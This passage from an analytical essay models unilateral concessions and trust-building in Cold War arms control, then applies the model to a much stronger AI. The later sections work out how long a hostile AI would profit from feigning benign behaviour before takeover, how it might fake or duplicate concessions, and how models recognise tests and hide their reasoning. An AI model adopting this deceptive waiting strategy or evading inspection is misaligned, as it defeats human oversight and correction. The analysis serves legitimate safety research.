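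American and British officials also said the reforms influenced them. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union and later ambassador to Moscow, thought changing Soviet attitudes to human rights had probably done most to persuade Shultz that the two governments had compatible goals. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, treated the reforms as a sign that arms talks could succeed. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst of the period later singled out the Communist Party conference of June 1988, which dealt mainly with domestic politics, and the removal of several conservatives from high office that September. He thought skeptics could no longer plausibly say after these events that the reforms were all talk.

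Bowen's argument about political risk suggests another reason reform might persuade foreign officials. Elections and a freer press reduce a leader's control over domestic politics more obviously than withdrawing tanks does. They also make the leader's promises less secure, because the people he has empowered may remove him.

But domestic reform did not convince Scowcroft, who had seen almost all of these changes by the spring of 1989 and was still suspicious. Bush's doubts seem to have eased only later that year, after American intelligence had confirmed the withdrawals and Gorbachev had let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. According to Mueller (2015), in *At Cold War's End*, Bush left his first summit with Gorbachev, at Malta in December 1989, convinced that Gorbachev was genuinely committed to major reform.

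Reform at home therefore seems the better explanation for Reagan, Shultz and Thatcher, and changes in Soviet behavior abroad for Bush and his advisers. The two are hard to separate completely because each made the other more believable. In the UN speech announcing the troop cuts, Gorbachev also said that the Soviet Union no longer held anyone in prison for political or religious beliefs, that he was considering an end to the jamming of foreign broadcasts, and that every nation should be free to choose its own system. An American who doubted one of these promises could see whether he kept the others.

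### What Gorbachev's side lost

Within three years of the speech, the Soviet Union had lost its allies in Eastern Europe and accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. In December 1991 Gorbachev resigned and the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

Gorbachev received little in return. On Germany, Forsberg writes, NATO offered a declaration of friendship but no concrete changes to its structure. Germany would have accepted the limits on its army anyway in the conventional arms talks, and Western economic aid was far too small to rescue the Soviet economy. Collins thinks this experience fed a sense of betrayal in Russia during the 1990s, which helped nationalist politicians and made others less willing to cooperate with the West.

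The force cuts did not cause most of these losses. Even after the cuts, the Soviet Union would have had 24 divisions and about 5,000 tanks in Eastern Europe, far more than it needed to suppress a protest movement. It lost its allies because Gorbachev refused to use those forces and because the people of Eastern Europe did not want their governments. Economic problems and the republics' demands for independence would have threatened the Soviet Union even without the cuts.

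Still, Osgood's security rules did not protect Gorbachev. He followed them by keeping the Soviet nuclear deterrent and enough conventional strength to resist an attack. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union, but nuclear weapons could not hold the Warsaw Pact together when its members wanted to leave, or protect Gorbachev from his own officials.

If the purpose of GRIT is to make an adversary less afraid, the case is a partial success. Gorbachev's concessions helped convince Western governments that he did not intend to attack them, and the Cold War in Europe ended without a war between the superpowers. But those governments were slow to reciprocate, and what followed would give little encouragement to a leader who wants to preserve his country's power.

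In September 1991, Bush began the exchange that looked most like GRIT by announcing that the United States would unilaterally withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas. Gorbachev responded with similar Soviet cuts just over a week later, less than three months before he left office.

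## Concessions by the stronger side to a side that cannot match them

By September 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart. Hard-line officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, several republics had declared independence, and thousands of nuclear warheads were in places that might soon be separate countries. The United States was now clearly the stronger side, and this time its president made the first concession.

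### Bush's offer and the Soviet answer

In a televised speech on 27 September, Bush promised large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for battlefields and naval combat. The United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons, about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. Its surface ships and attack submarines would stop carrying nuclear weapons in normal circumstances, which affected roughly 500 more weapons. Bush also ended the round-the-clock alert of American bombers and cancelled several new weapons. He asked the Soviets to take similar steps but did not wait for them to agree.

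Gorbachev replied eight days later. People now call the two sets of promises the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all of them | Destroy artillery shells, missile warheads and mines |
| Ships and attack submarines | Remove tactical weapons, destroy many and store the rest | Remove tactical weapons and store them |
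| Heavy bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel mobile versions of two long-range missiles, and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile long-range missile, and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev also promised to separate nuclear warheads from air defense missiles and destroy some of them. He announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Bush did not match. But Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that the Soviets "largely reciprocated in kind" on tactical weapons.

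A second exchange began in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, when Bush announced that the United States would stop buying several long-range weapons, including the B-2 bomber once it had twenty. The next day the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, repeated Gorbachev's promises and went somewhat further on tactical weapons carried by aircraft.

### Why Bush did not negotiate

The treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate. A treaty on tactical weapons would probably have been harder, because they are small and easy to hide and neither side had published how many it had. Bush also could not be sure that the Soviet government would last long enough to sign one, and the Soviet Union lasted less than three more months.

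American officials had begun to worry less about a Soviet attack than about who would control the warheads. A new country might keep the ones on its soil, or someone might steal them, so waiting for an agreement had become risky.

The United States gave up little that it still wanted. Most of the territory its short-range missiles in western Germany could reach was in eastern Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were no longer enemies. The United States kept its long-range nuclear forces and some nuclear bombs in Europe. It also implicitly reserved the right to put nuclear weapons back on its ships in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. If Gorbachev had ignored the speech, the United States would have been about as safe from a Soviet attack as before.

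Above all, Bush wanted the Soviets to gather their warheads into secure storage, which only they could do. They did it quickly, and by May 1992 the last tactical warheads had left Ukraine for Russia.

The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush's initiatives adopted proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. This probably helped the Soviets see them as real concessions, since people tend to value a concession more when they asked for it. But it also makes the initiatives weaker evidence of American goodwill, because the United States had rejected the proposals until they no longer required a sacrifice.

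Bidgood treats Bush's initiatives, like Kennedy's in 1963, as a use of GRIT. They fit Osgood's rules better than Kennedy's speech did, because Bush announced several steps at once, carried them out without conditions and followed them with more. But the Soviets had their own urgent reasons to collect their warheads. Even a hostile Soviet government would not have wanted to lose them to Ukraine, so Bush could learn less about Soviet intentions from the response than the scale of the cuts might suggest.

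### Cuts that nobody could count

The exchange was fast but hard to verify, because neither side had to let inspectors in or say how many weapons it had started with. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, a range larger than the whole American stockpile. Khrushchev's troop cuts had also been hard to verify.

The missing figures mattered more as relations got worse. American officials later accused Russia of keeping some ground-launched warheads that it had promised to destroy, which Russia denied. Outside analysts now estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads and the United States about 200. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead an "intolerable disadvantage," according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang,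 2026).

Both governments have also partly reversed their concessions. Russia said in 2023 that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, which had given up its Soviet ones three decades earlier. Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for American attack submarines. Concessions lasted best when a government destroyed weapons, because it can return a stored warhead to a ship much faster than it can build a new one.

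Bush still had good reason not to wait for a treaty. The 1991 exchange removed more weapons in less time than any negotiation could have, and Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents it as an alternative model for arms control. But the two sides never added inspections, though they could have in the friendlier years that followed, so each came to depend on the other's promise without being able to check it.

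### Putin's offer to keep the New START limits

The most recent similar attempt was much less successful. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to these limits for another year if the United States "acts in a similar spirit," according to *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025).

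President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. In the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, issued the day before the treaty expired, Russia complained that its ideas had been "deliberately left unanswered" and declared both countries free of their obligations. Liang reports that a week later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would still stay within the limits, but only as long as the United States did. Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead.

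The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that Trump had turned down Putin's offer and that no negotiations were under way. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

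Putin's offer differed from Bush's in ways that matter for trust. Bush unilaterally destroyed weapons, as he had said he would. Putin offered only not to add any, on the condition that the United States did the same. Satellites can count launchers fairly well, but the warhead limit is hard to check without inspections, as *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford's research center CISAC, explains. The American government already thought that Russia might have exceeded that limit in 2024.

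Russia's offer had some substance. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits. If she was right, Russia was offering to give up a real advantage for a year. The United States could also have accepted with almost no sacrifice, by staying within limits it was already observing.

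Distrust therefore seems to be only part of the reason for the administration's silence. It wanted a treaty that covered China's growing arsenal and Russia's tactical weapons, and another year of New START would have covered neither. Reagan had declined to join Gorbachev's test halt for a similar reason. Russia's tactical weapons were a problem partly because the promises made in 1991 had never become a treaty.

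### How an initiator can afford to get nothing back

Bush could make his offer without conditions because most of it was worth doing however the Soviets responded. McManus and her coauthors make an argument about domestic reform that helps to explain the end of the Cold War. Their model shows how much it matters whether a concession is worth making regardless of the other side's response.

Their model adds a number, β, to a two-round game like Kydd's. β measures how independent the payoff from each side's first-round choice is of what the other side does. If β is 0, what a side gains or loses by conceding depends entirely on the other side's actions, which is roughly the situation of a country reducing its border defenses. If β is 1, the other side's actions make no difference. Reforming a welfare system would be close to 1. Allowing a free press would be somewhere in the middle, because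 a foreign government could meddle through the newspapers.

Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Two more numbers complete a benign side's payoffs:

- k is what it loses if it cooperates and the other side defects.
- L is what it gets if it defects and the other side cooperates.

Now suppose a benign initiator is certain to get nothing back in the first round. If it concedes, it keeps the independent part of the benefit, β, but suffers the rest of the loss from being exploited, (1 − β)k. If it refuses to concede, it gets βL. Conceding is therefore better when β − (1 − β)k is greater than βL, which simplifies to:

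β > k/(1 + k − L)

McManus and her coauthors use k = 0.9 and L = −0.1. The negative L means a benign side would slightly regret exploiting a partner. The threshold is 0.9/(1 + 0.9 + 0.1), or 0.45. If β is 0.7, for example, an initiator that concedes and gets nothing back still ends up with 0.43, compared with −0.07 if it had refused.

If the payoff depended entirely on the response and there were no later round, a benign side with the same k and L would cooperate only if its trust were at least 0.45. An initiator whose concession has a β of 0.45 is in the same position as one with a 45% chance of a response. Independence can therefore substitute for trust, so a side with very little trust can still reasonably move first.

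Independence also removes Kydd's upper limit on the size of the first step. Above the threshold, a benign initiator gains more from a larger step, so it no longer has to find exactly the right size.

### What the responder learns

A concession that benefits the initiator anyway may sound like poor evidence of goodwill, as Khrushchev's troop cuts did to American officials.

To reassure the other side, a policy has to suit a benign government and not a hostile one. A hostile Soviet Union would also have wanted workers in its factories. It would have been much less willing to let newspapers criticize the government, if the people who wanted to dominate Europe were mostly the same people who wanted to control the press. McManus and her coauthors find that even a moderate correlation between a government's domestic and foreign aims can be enough, though the other side learns more when the correlation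 is stronger.

The right policy depends on who is watching. In 1958 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on Egyptian Communists, and American officials who had recently compared him to Hitler became keen to repair relations. Though illiberal, the crackdown suggested that he would not side with Moscow. An observer in Moscow would have seen the same arrests as a reason to trust him less.

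Independence also makes a refusal more informative. A government that refuses to withdraw its tanks can always say, perhaps truthfully, that it fears an attack, but it can't give that reason for refusing to release a dissident, because his release would give its rival almost nothing to exploit.

The weakest part of the argument is the correlation between tolerance at home and restraint abroad. Nobody can observe it directly, and officials may see whatever correlation they already believe in. Many governments are tolerant at home and aggressive abroad, or the reverse. A responder that misjudges the correlation will confidently trust the wrong governments.

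### When one-sided trust-building works

Usually both sides in the model concede in the first round if they are benign. But McManus and her coauthors find an outcome in which only the initiator concedes. The responder refuses to cooperate in the first round whether it is benign or hostile, and the initiator knows this in advance. Only a benign initiator concedes anyway, so the responder then knows which type it faces. If both sides are benign, they cooperate in the second round.

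This happens only when the responder's first-round choice depends heavily on what the initiator does, and the responder distrusts the initiator too much to risk moving before it sees the initiator act. The responder is not testing the initiator's patience for its own sake.

The initiator's trust in the responder must also fall within a certain range. There is a lower limit because the initiator learns nothing from the first round, in which benign and hostile responders both give it nothing. It therefore enters the second round with the same trust it had at the start. With k = 0.9 and L = −0.1, it needs a trust of at least 0.45 to cooperate in that round. Below that level, the initiator will be too afraid to continue even if the responder is fully convinced of the initiator's good intentions.

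The upper limit exists because a hostile initiator has good reason to fake the concession if it is confident that the responder will cooperate later. Suppose β is 0.7 and a hostile side values exploiting its partner at 2. An unanswered concession gives it 0.43 instead of 1.4, a loss of 0.97. In return, it gets a chance to exploit the responder in the second round, worth 2 multiplied by its trust that the responder will cooperate. Faking is therefore worthwhile only if that trust is above about 0.49.

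That leaves a narrow range, from 0.45 to 0.49, but the initiator can widen it by making a bigger concession. If the first round matters one and a half times as much as the second, a hostile initiator gives up 1.46 by pretending, and the upper limit rises to about 0.73. A benign initiator prefers the larger concession anyway, because β is above the threshold.

When concessions could be either one-sided or mutual, the responder does better if the initiator concedes alone, so it has a reason to hold back even when it could safely reciprocate. If the responder does not reciprocate, the initiator cannot tell whether the responder is afraid or just enjoying the advantage.

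### South Korea in 1961

McManus and her coauthors illustrate one-sided trust-building with the military coup in South Korea in May 1961. The United States had fought to keep the country from coming under Communist rule and was unsure about its new rulers. Their leader, Park Chung-hee, had once had Communist ties, and American intelligence analysts wrote that they could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent.

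American officials disavowed the coup and decided to wait. Recognition and aid were the most valuable things they could offer, but giving either to Park would be wasteful and embarrassing if he turned out to be on the other side. In the model's terms, their choice had low payoff independence and their trust was low.

Park's position was nearly the reverse. His government suppressed Communists, attacked corruption and began to reorganize the economy, all for its own reasons. It also somewhat trusted the United States, because it expected American support once it had proved it was anti-Communist.

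In October the American ambassador, Samuel Berger, reported that the new government had taken hold with energy and determination and offered "much hope." Park visited the White House before the end of the year. South Korea later sent soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam.

The case shows that a responder can come to trust an initiator without giving it anything first. But the initiator, Park's government, was much weaker than the United States, so this is not an example of a strong country reassuring a weak one. It needed American money and protection, while the United States could comfortably wait for Park to prove himself.

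Park's dependence also makes his behavior less convincing as evidence that he was anti-Communist. He expected a great deal of American support if he looked anti-Communist, and the model's upper limit applies in that situation. A secret Communist in his place would also have had good reason to arrest a few comrades to get the aid. The crackdown was good evidence only because it was thorough enough to destroy the movement such a person would have wanted to lead. It also helped that the two governments already had a common enemy across the border, whereas American and Soviet leaders had no common enemy during most of the Cold War.

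McManus and her coauthors chose the case to illustrate their model, so we cannot infer from it how often one-sided trust-building succeeds. They suggest that other right-wing dictatorships reassured the United States in the same way, but they have not tested this systematically.

### What greater strength changes

A stronger initiator differs from Park mainly in having less to fear. If the responder is too weak to take much advantage of a concession, k is small. When k is 0.1 instead of 0.9 and L is still −0.1, the threshold for β falls from 0.45 to about 0.08. A very strong side can therefore make almost any concession without a response, including concessions whose payoff depends heavily on one.

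Unfortunately, this is just as true of a hostile strong side. The next table shows how much a hostile initiator gives up by making a concession it knows will go unanswered, again assuming it values exploitation at 2.

| | Evenly matched (k = 0.9) | Much stronger (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Concession whose payoff mostly depends on the response (β = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Concession whose payoff is mostly independent (β = 0.7) | 0.97 | 0.73 |

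When the sides are evenly matched, a hostile initiator finds both kinds of concession about equally painful. When it is much stronger, the pain of faking the first kind falls to just over a fifth of what it was, because most of that pain came from the fear that the other side would take advantage. The pain of faking the second kind falls by only a quarter, because a hostile side dislikes that kind of concession for what it is, and being stronger doesn't change this much.

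A strong country that wants to reassure a weak one will not achieve much by withdrawing a few tanks that it can easily spare. It has to withdraw many more, or choose a policy that a hostile government in its place would hate. Bush's cuts illustrate the problem with concessions that are easy to make. The United States still had thousands of long-range warheads, so it could give up its nuclear artillery with almost no loss of military strength, and an American government with much worse intentions could have done the same.

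A stronger side that can concede safely may still not want to, especially if Lawler is right that unequal power makes people less conciliatory. The United States left Khrushchev's and Gorbachev's concessions largely unanswered, and it made its own large offer only when Soviet weakness had become dangerous to the United States.

### Trust without reciprocation

Osgood called his strategy "reciprocated" initiatives, and under his rules a side takes greater risks only if its adversary reciprocates. The model and the Korean case suggest that reciprocation is not always necessary, depending on whose trust is in question.

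The responder can learn about the initiator without giving anything back, provided the initiator makes a concession that a hostile one would have refused to make. The lack of a return concession does not weaken this evidence and may strengthen it. An initiator that keeps conceding while getting nothing is harder to suspect of seeking an immediate reward, although it may still be hoping for a larger one later.

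The initiator learns about the responder only from what the responder does, so silence is no evidence either way if a benign responder and a hostile one would both stay silent. An initiator that plans to become more vulnerable later therefore needs a response at some point, or another source of trust, such as the common enemy that Park and the Americans shared.

Apart from its role in building trust, reciprocation protects the initiator from gradual losses. Without it, a responder could keep collecting concessions until the initiator was seriously weaker. With k at 0.9, ten unanswered concessions that depend fully on the response reduce the initiator's payoff by 9 in total. If β is 0.7, the same number leaves it 4.3 better off than mutual defection would have. In the first case the initiator must eventually stop, however much it wants to be trusted, but in the second it can continue indefinitely.

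A side therefore doesn't need reciprocation if its concessions are worth making anyway, or if it is so strong that exploitation would hardly hurt it. Strength does more to make concessions safe than to build trust, because the weaker side may reasonably wonder whether a step that carried so little risk for the stronger side proves anything.

The weaker side has a further reason to hesitate, even if it correctly concludes that the stronger side is benign today. It may have no means of resisting if the stronger side later changes its mind or its leader. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, the long-range ones in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994. Yeltsin's government may have been sincere, but twenty years later a different Russian president seized Crimea.

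## What a concession by a much stronger AI would prove

An AI that can overpower humans, or soon will be able to, might make a concession such as switching off half the computers it runs on, reporting a flaw in the software that confines it, or helping build a tool for inspecting its own reasoning. Humans could not match such a concession, but they could still learn from it if a hostile AI would have been less likely to make it.

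### Three concessions that may count as one

The numbers in the next few examples are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose humans think there is a 20% chance that an AI is benign. Suppose also that a benign AI would make a certain concession 90% of the time, and a hostile one 30% of the time. If the AI concedes, the chance that it is benign rises to 43%, by the same calculation as for governments.

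If the AI makes a second and a third concession, with the same probabilities each time, the chance rises to 69% and then to 87%. Osgood hoped a long run of friendly acts would have roughly this effect.

An AI able to overpower humans can surely plan three moves ahead, but the calculation assumes that a hostile AI decides on each concession separately, so that making the first doesn't change the probability that it will make the second. Suppose instead that a hostile AI decides once whether to pretend to be benign. It pretends with probability 0.3, and if it does, it makes all three concessions. If a benign AI makes all three with probability 0.9, humans should put the probability that the AI is benign at 43% after the third concession, the same as after the first.

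Humans would not know which kind of hostile AI they might face. If half of hostile AIs plan ahead and half decide each time whether to concede, three concessions raise the chance that the AI is not hostile to 58%. Further concessions can never raise it above 60%, because they cannot rule out the hostile AIs that plan ahead.

A single concession that a hostile AI posing as benign would refuse is stronger evidence of good intentions than a long series that it would accept. If humans are 43% confident that an AI is benign, a concession that nine in ten benign AIs but only one in 20 hostile ones would make raises their confidence to 93%. That may not be enough. If a betrayal would do 100 times as much harm as cooperation would do good, humans would need to be 99% confident. Getting there from 20% would take a single concession that nine in ten benign AIs but fewer than one in 440 hostile ones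 would make.

### How long a hostile AI would wait

A hostile AI has a reason to plan ahead if it expects to become stronger. Suppose it gives up 1 unit in every period while it hides its hostility, and wins 1,000 units when it is strong enough to take over. It values each period at 0.99 of the one before, and it gets nothing if it reveals itself early.

If the AI pretends for T periods, it gives up 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which adds up to 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ). At the start, it values the prize at 1,000 × 0.99ᵀ. The AI therefore gains by pretending as long as 0.99ᵀ is more than 1/11, which is true for about 238 periods, or nearly 20 years if a period is a month.

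Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Longest wait that still pays |
|---|---|
| None | 238 periods |
| The prize is 2,000 | 302 |
| The concession costs 2 per period | 178 |
| The concession costs 10 per period | 68 |
| The concession costs 100 per period | 9 |
| The AI values each period at 0.999 of the one before | 692 |

Humans learn almost nothing from a small regular concession unless a hostile AI would expect to wait decades for its chance, and given how fast AI is improving, it probably wouldn't. The last row is also worrying, because there is no particular reason to think an AI would be as impatient as a person or a government facing an election.

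The reward for continuing the deception also grows with time. For an AI that has to wait 200 periods, the deception is worth only 47 units at the outset. When 50 periods remain, the AI has already made its earlier sacrifices, and continuing is worth 566 units. Humans would become more confident as the record of good behavior grew longer, but a hostile AI would become less tempted to break that record before its chance came.

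Inspection reduces how long a hostile AI would find it worthwhile to pretend. If humans have a 1% chance of discovering the deception in each period, and the AI gets nothing once discovered, pretending is worthwhile for up to 151 periods, compared with 238 without inspection. If they have a 10% chance, the limit falls to 40. In this example, a 10% chance of discovery deters a hostile AI more than making it give up ten times as much in the concession.

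### An AI that could win today

Restraint is much better evidence if the AI could already take over. If an AI is sure it would win 1,000 units by taking over now, waiting one period loses it 10 units of value, on top of the 1 unit it concedes. It gives up 11 units in total, whereas an AI still too weak to take over gives up only 1.

A hostile AI in this position would wait only if its chances were improving. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success today and will eventually have a 95% chance. Waiting is worthwhile only if the improvement arrives within four periods. If its chance today were 50% instead, it would wait up to 55 periods for the same 95%. So an AI that is almost certain to win and still holds back for 10 or 20 periods is probably not hostile, unless it is extremely patient.

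Humans can draw this conclusion only if they know that the AI has the power. An AI with a 10% chance of success now and a 95% chance in 100 periods does best to wait, and in the meantime it behaves like a benign AI. Humans who overestimated its strength would mistake its caution for goodwill. A hostile AI could encourage this mistake by exaggerating its power, as Khrushchev did with his missile force, although frightened humans might then try to shut it down.

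Humans also get this better evidence too late to use it in deciding whether to let the AI become so strong, because it comes only when the AI no longer needs their permission for anything. By then they can do little if the AI turns out to be hostile, though they can stop treating it as an enemy if it turns out to be benign.

### What a dominant country could promise

The closest published analysis concerns a country with powerful AI rather than an AI acting for itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to gain AI that would let it dominate them. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They accept that rivals might fear trampling, and that this fear could lead to a preventive war even if the advantage turned out to be impossible.

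In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive and sends a signal. A rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

The United States cannot prove that it is restrained by making a sacrifice that doesn't depend on what happens later, such as destroying something valuable. This is the most obvious signal, but an aggressive United States would sacrifice even more to avoid a war. Let c be the United States' loss from a war and V what an aggressive United States would gain by trampling its rival. A restrained United States would sacrifice up to c to avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to c + V, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to trample. If c is 10 and V is 1,000, the restrained type would sacrifice up to 10 and the aggressive type up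 to 1,010, so any sacrifice too large for the aggressive type is also too large for the restrained type.

Splitting the concession into installments fails for the same reason, which reveals a problem with the table of waiting times. Humans could reduce the time a hostile AI is willing to wait to nine periods by demanding 100 units in each, but a benign AI would have to give up the same amount and might refuse.

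Kydd's range of revealing concessions depends on benign sides being willing to risk more for cooperation than hostile ones. Patell and Guest's model reverses this condition. In it, a restrained country gains nothing from its advantage, so the aggressive one always has more at stake. That assumption may not hold for an AI. A benign AI might value a good future shared with humans as highly as a hostile one values conquest, and then humans could tell them apart by a large enough sacrifice. But humans would have to know how much each type valued its goal, and it is hard to see how they could.

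Patell and Guest have more hope for penalties that fall only on a country that breaks its word. Rivals of the United States would never find out which type they face, but they wouldn't need to, because even an aggressive United States will leave them alone if the penalty is at least V.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries cannot punish a state that already dominates them. One suggestion is for the United States to house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. But powerful AI might make the United States so rich that it hardly missed them, or so strong that it could seize them, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

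A country could also remove its own option to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI systems that refuse to help with trampling, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. They consider the stronger versions speculative, and admit that no one yet has a reliable way to make AI systems refuse a given kind of request.

Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders are replaced and power may change the people who hold it. In the model, a rival that believes the United States is restrained today should still attack if the chance that the United States later turns aggressive exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled is 100 times as bad as war, the threshold is 1%.

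Patell and Guest think reassuring rivals becomes much easier under realistic uncertainty. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, so a little reassurance could be enough to keep them from starting a war. The promise might also need to hold only until they caught up.

### From a dominant country to a dominant AI

The argument about sacrifices applies well to an AI that humans can still shut down. The threat of shutdown takes the place of preventive war, and a hostile AI has more to gain than a benign one by avoiding shutdown. Once humans can no longer shut the AI down, it doesn't need to reassure them, so a concession that involves a real sacrifice is harder to explain as a trick.

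Reputation would restrain a dominant AI less than it restrains the United States, where voters, courts and Congress might object to a broken promise. The AI would face no similar check unless other AIs were strong enough to hold it to its word. Humans also could not expect to catch up with it in a few years, as a rival country might, so its restraint would have to last much longer.

Changing intentions may also be a bigger problem with an AI. A government changes its leaders every few years, but developers can retrain an AI in weeks, and the AI may help design its own successor. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. They warn that this would be extremely difficult and could lock in badly chosen principles. An honest AI might therefore be able to promise very little on behalf of its successor.

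Humans have an advantage over America's rivals in foreclosure. China cannot decide how American companies train their models or install shutdown switches in American data centers, but the people who build an AI can do both before it becomes too strong to stop. As a concession, the AI could help them. If it found weaknesses in the shutdown system and the repairs worked, humans would be safer whatever its motives were, but they would still have to check that it had not withheld other weaknesses.

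### Real, complete and irreversible

American intelligence could count the tanks leaving East Germany. It would be harder to establish that an AI had given up everything it claimed to and could not simply take it back.

Humans might not understand what a much stronger AI had conceded. Kennedy gave up tests he was not ready to hold, and an AI could similarly surrender a method it had already replaced with a better one. The Soviets could in principle have learned the American test schedule, but humans who understood a technology far less well than the AI might have no way to work out how much it had given up, except by asking another AI that they also had to trust.

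An AI's concession is difficult to make complete because software is easy to copy. An AI that deletes a copy of itself in front of witnesses may have another elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls easy duplication a fundamental fact about AI systems, and lists difficulty in forming credible commitments among the obstacles that could prevent gains from cooperation between humans and AIs.

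Patell and Guest say a rival would have to verify two things about a country's AI. The systems the rival knows about must be unable or unwilling to trample it, and there must be no powerful systems that the rival doesn't know about. Ruling out hidden systems could require tracking large amounts of computing equipment across the whole country. Humans checking on an AI would have the same problem across the whole world, although a very large data center is hard to hide.

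An AI's concessions may be easy to reverse. People with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can cheaply undo some kinds of safety training. An AI that had lost a dangerous skill might also relearn it, or keep something it had used the skill to invent. The American and Soviet nuclear promises of 1991 lasted best where governments destroyed weapons instead of storing them. The nearest equivalent for an AI is probably destroying physical equipment such as chips, because replacing them takes time and factories, while restoring a deleted file may take a second.

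Humans can look inside an AI system, an advantage no government has ever had over another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe another model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. The description must contain more information if the reconstruction is more accurate. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

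If such tools worked on a much stronger AI, humans could check its sincerity directly and would depend much less on concessions. But the training did not specifically reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to use other methods to confirm what they found.

Reading what a model writes while it works on a problem is also becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Humans may therefore find it easiest to inspect the AIs they have least reason to fear.

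### Does good behavior carry over?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he treats controlling an AI's motives in those situations as the central task. People already have a lot of experience with AI systems, but nearly all of it comes from situations in which the AI could not overpower them, so its value as evidence depends on how well behavior carries over to dangerous inputs.

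Good behavior in a test may not carry over even to ordinary use. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developers did not want, the model scored 0%, the best possible result. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had recognized the tests. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the score rose to 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition.

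Tampering with a model's internal activity might change its behavior in other ways, so the true rate may not be 8%. People also behave better when someone is watching, and this doesn't make them hostile. But to learn how an AI would use real power, humans may have to offer it pretend power, and they will learn little if it realizes the power isn't real.

Training can also make a concession less informative. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training a model on situations resembling a particular test reduced misbehavior on that test but not in separate audits. Anthropic called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Similarly, if developers trained an AI to accept shutdown politely, benign and hostile versions might both learn to do so, and its politeness would then not help distinguish them.

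Other training worked better. Anthropic found that three kinds of material improved behavior in tests that looked nothing like them: documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which the model advised people on ethical problems. Teaching a model to explain why one action was better than another helped more than showing it examples of good conduct.

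*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

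This is good evidence that improvements can spread beyond the cases used in training. But the study deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. No benchmark measures what an AI does when it has a real chance to take over, and a model 4.7 times larger is not necessarily much closer to having that chance.

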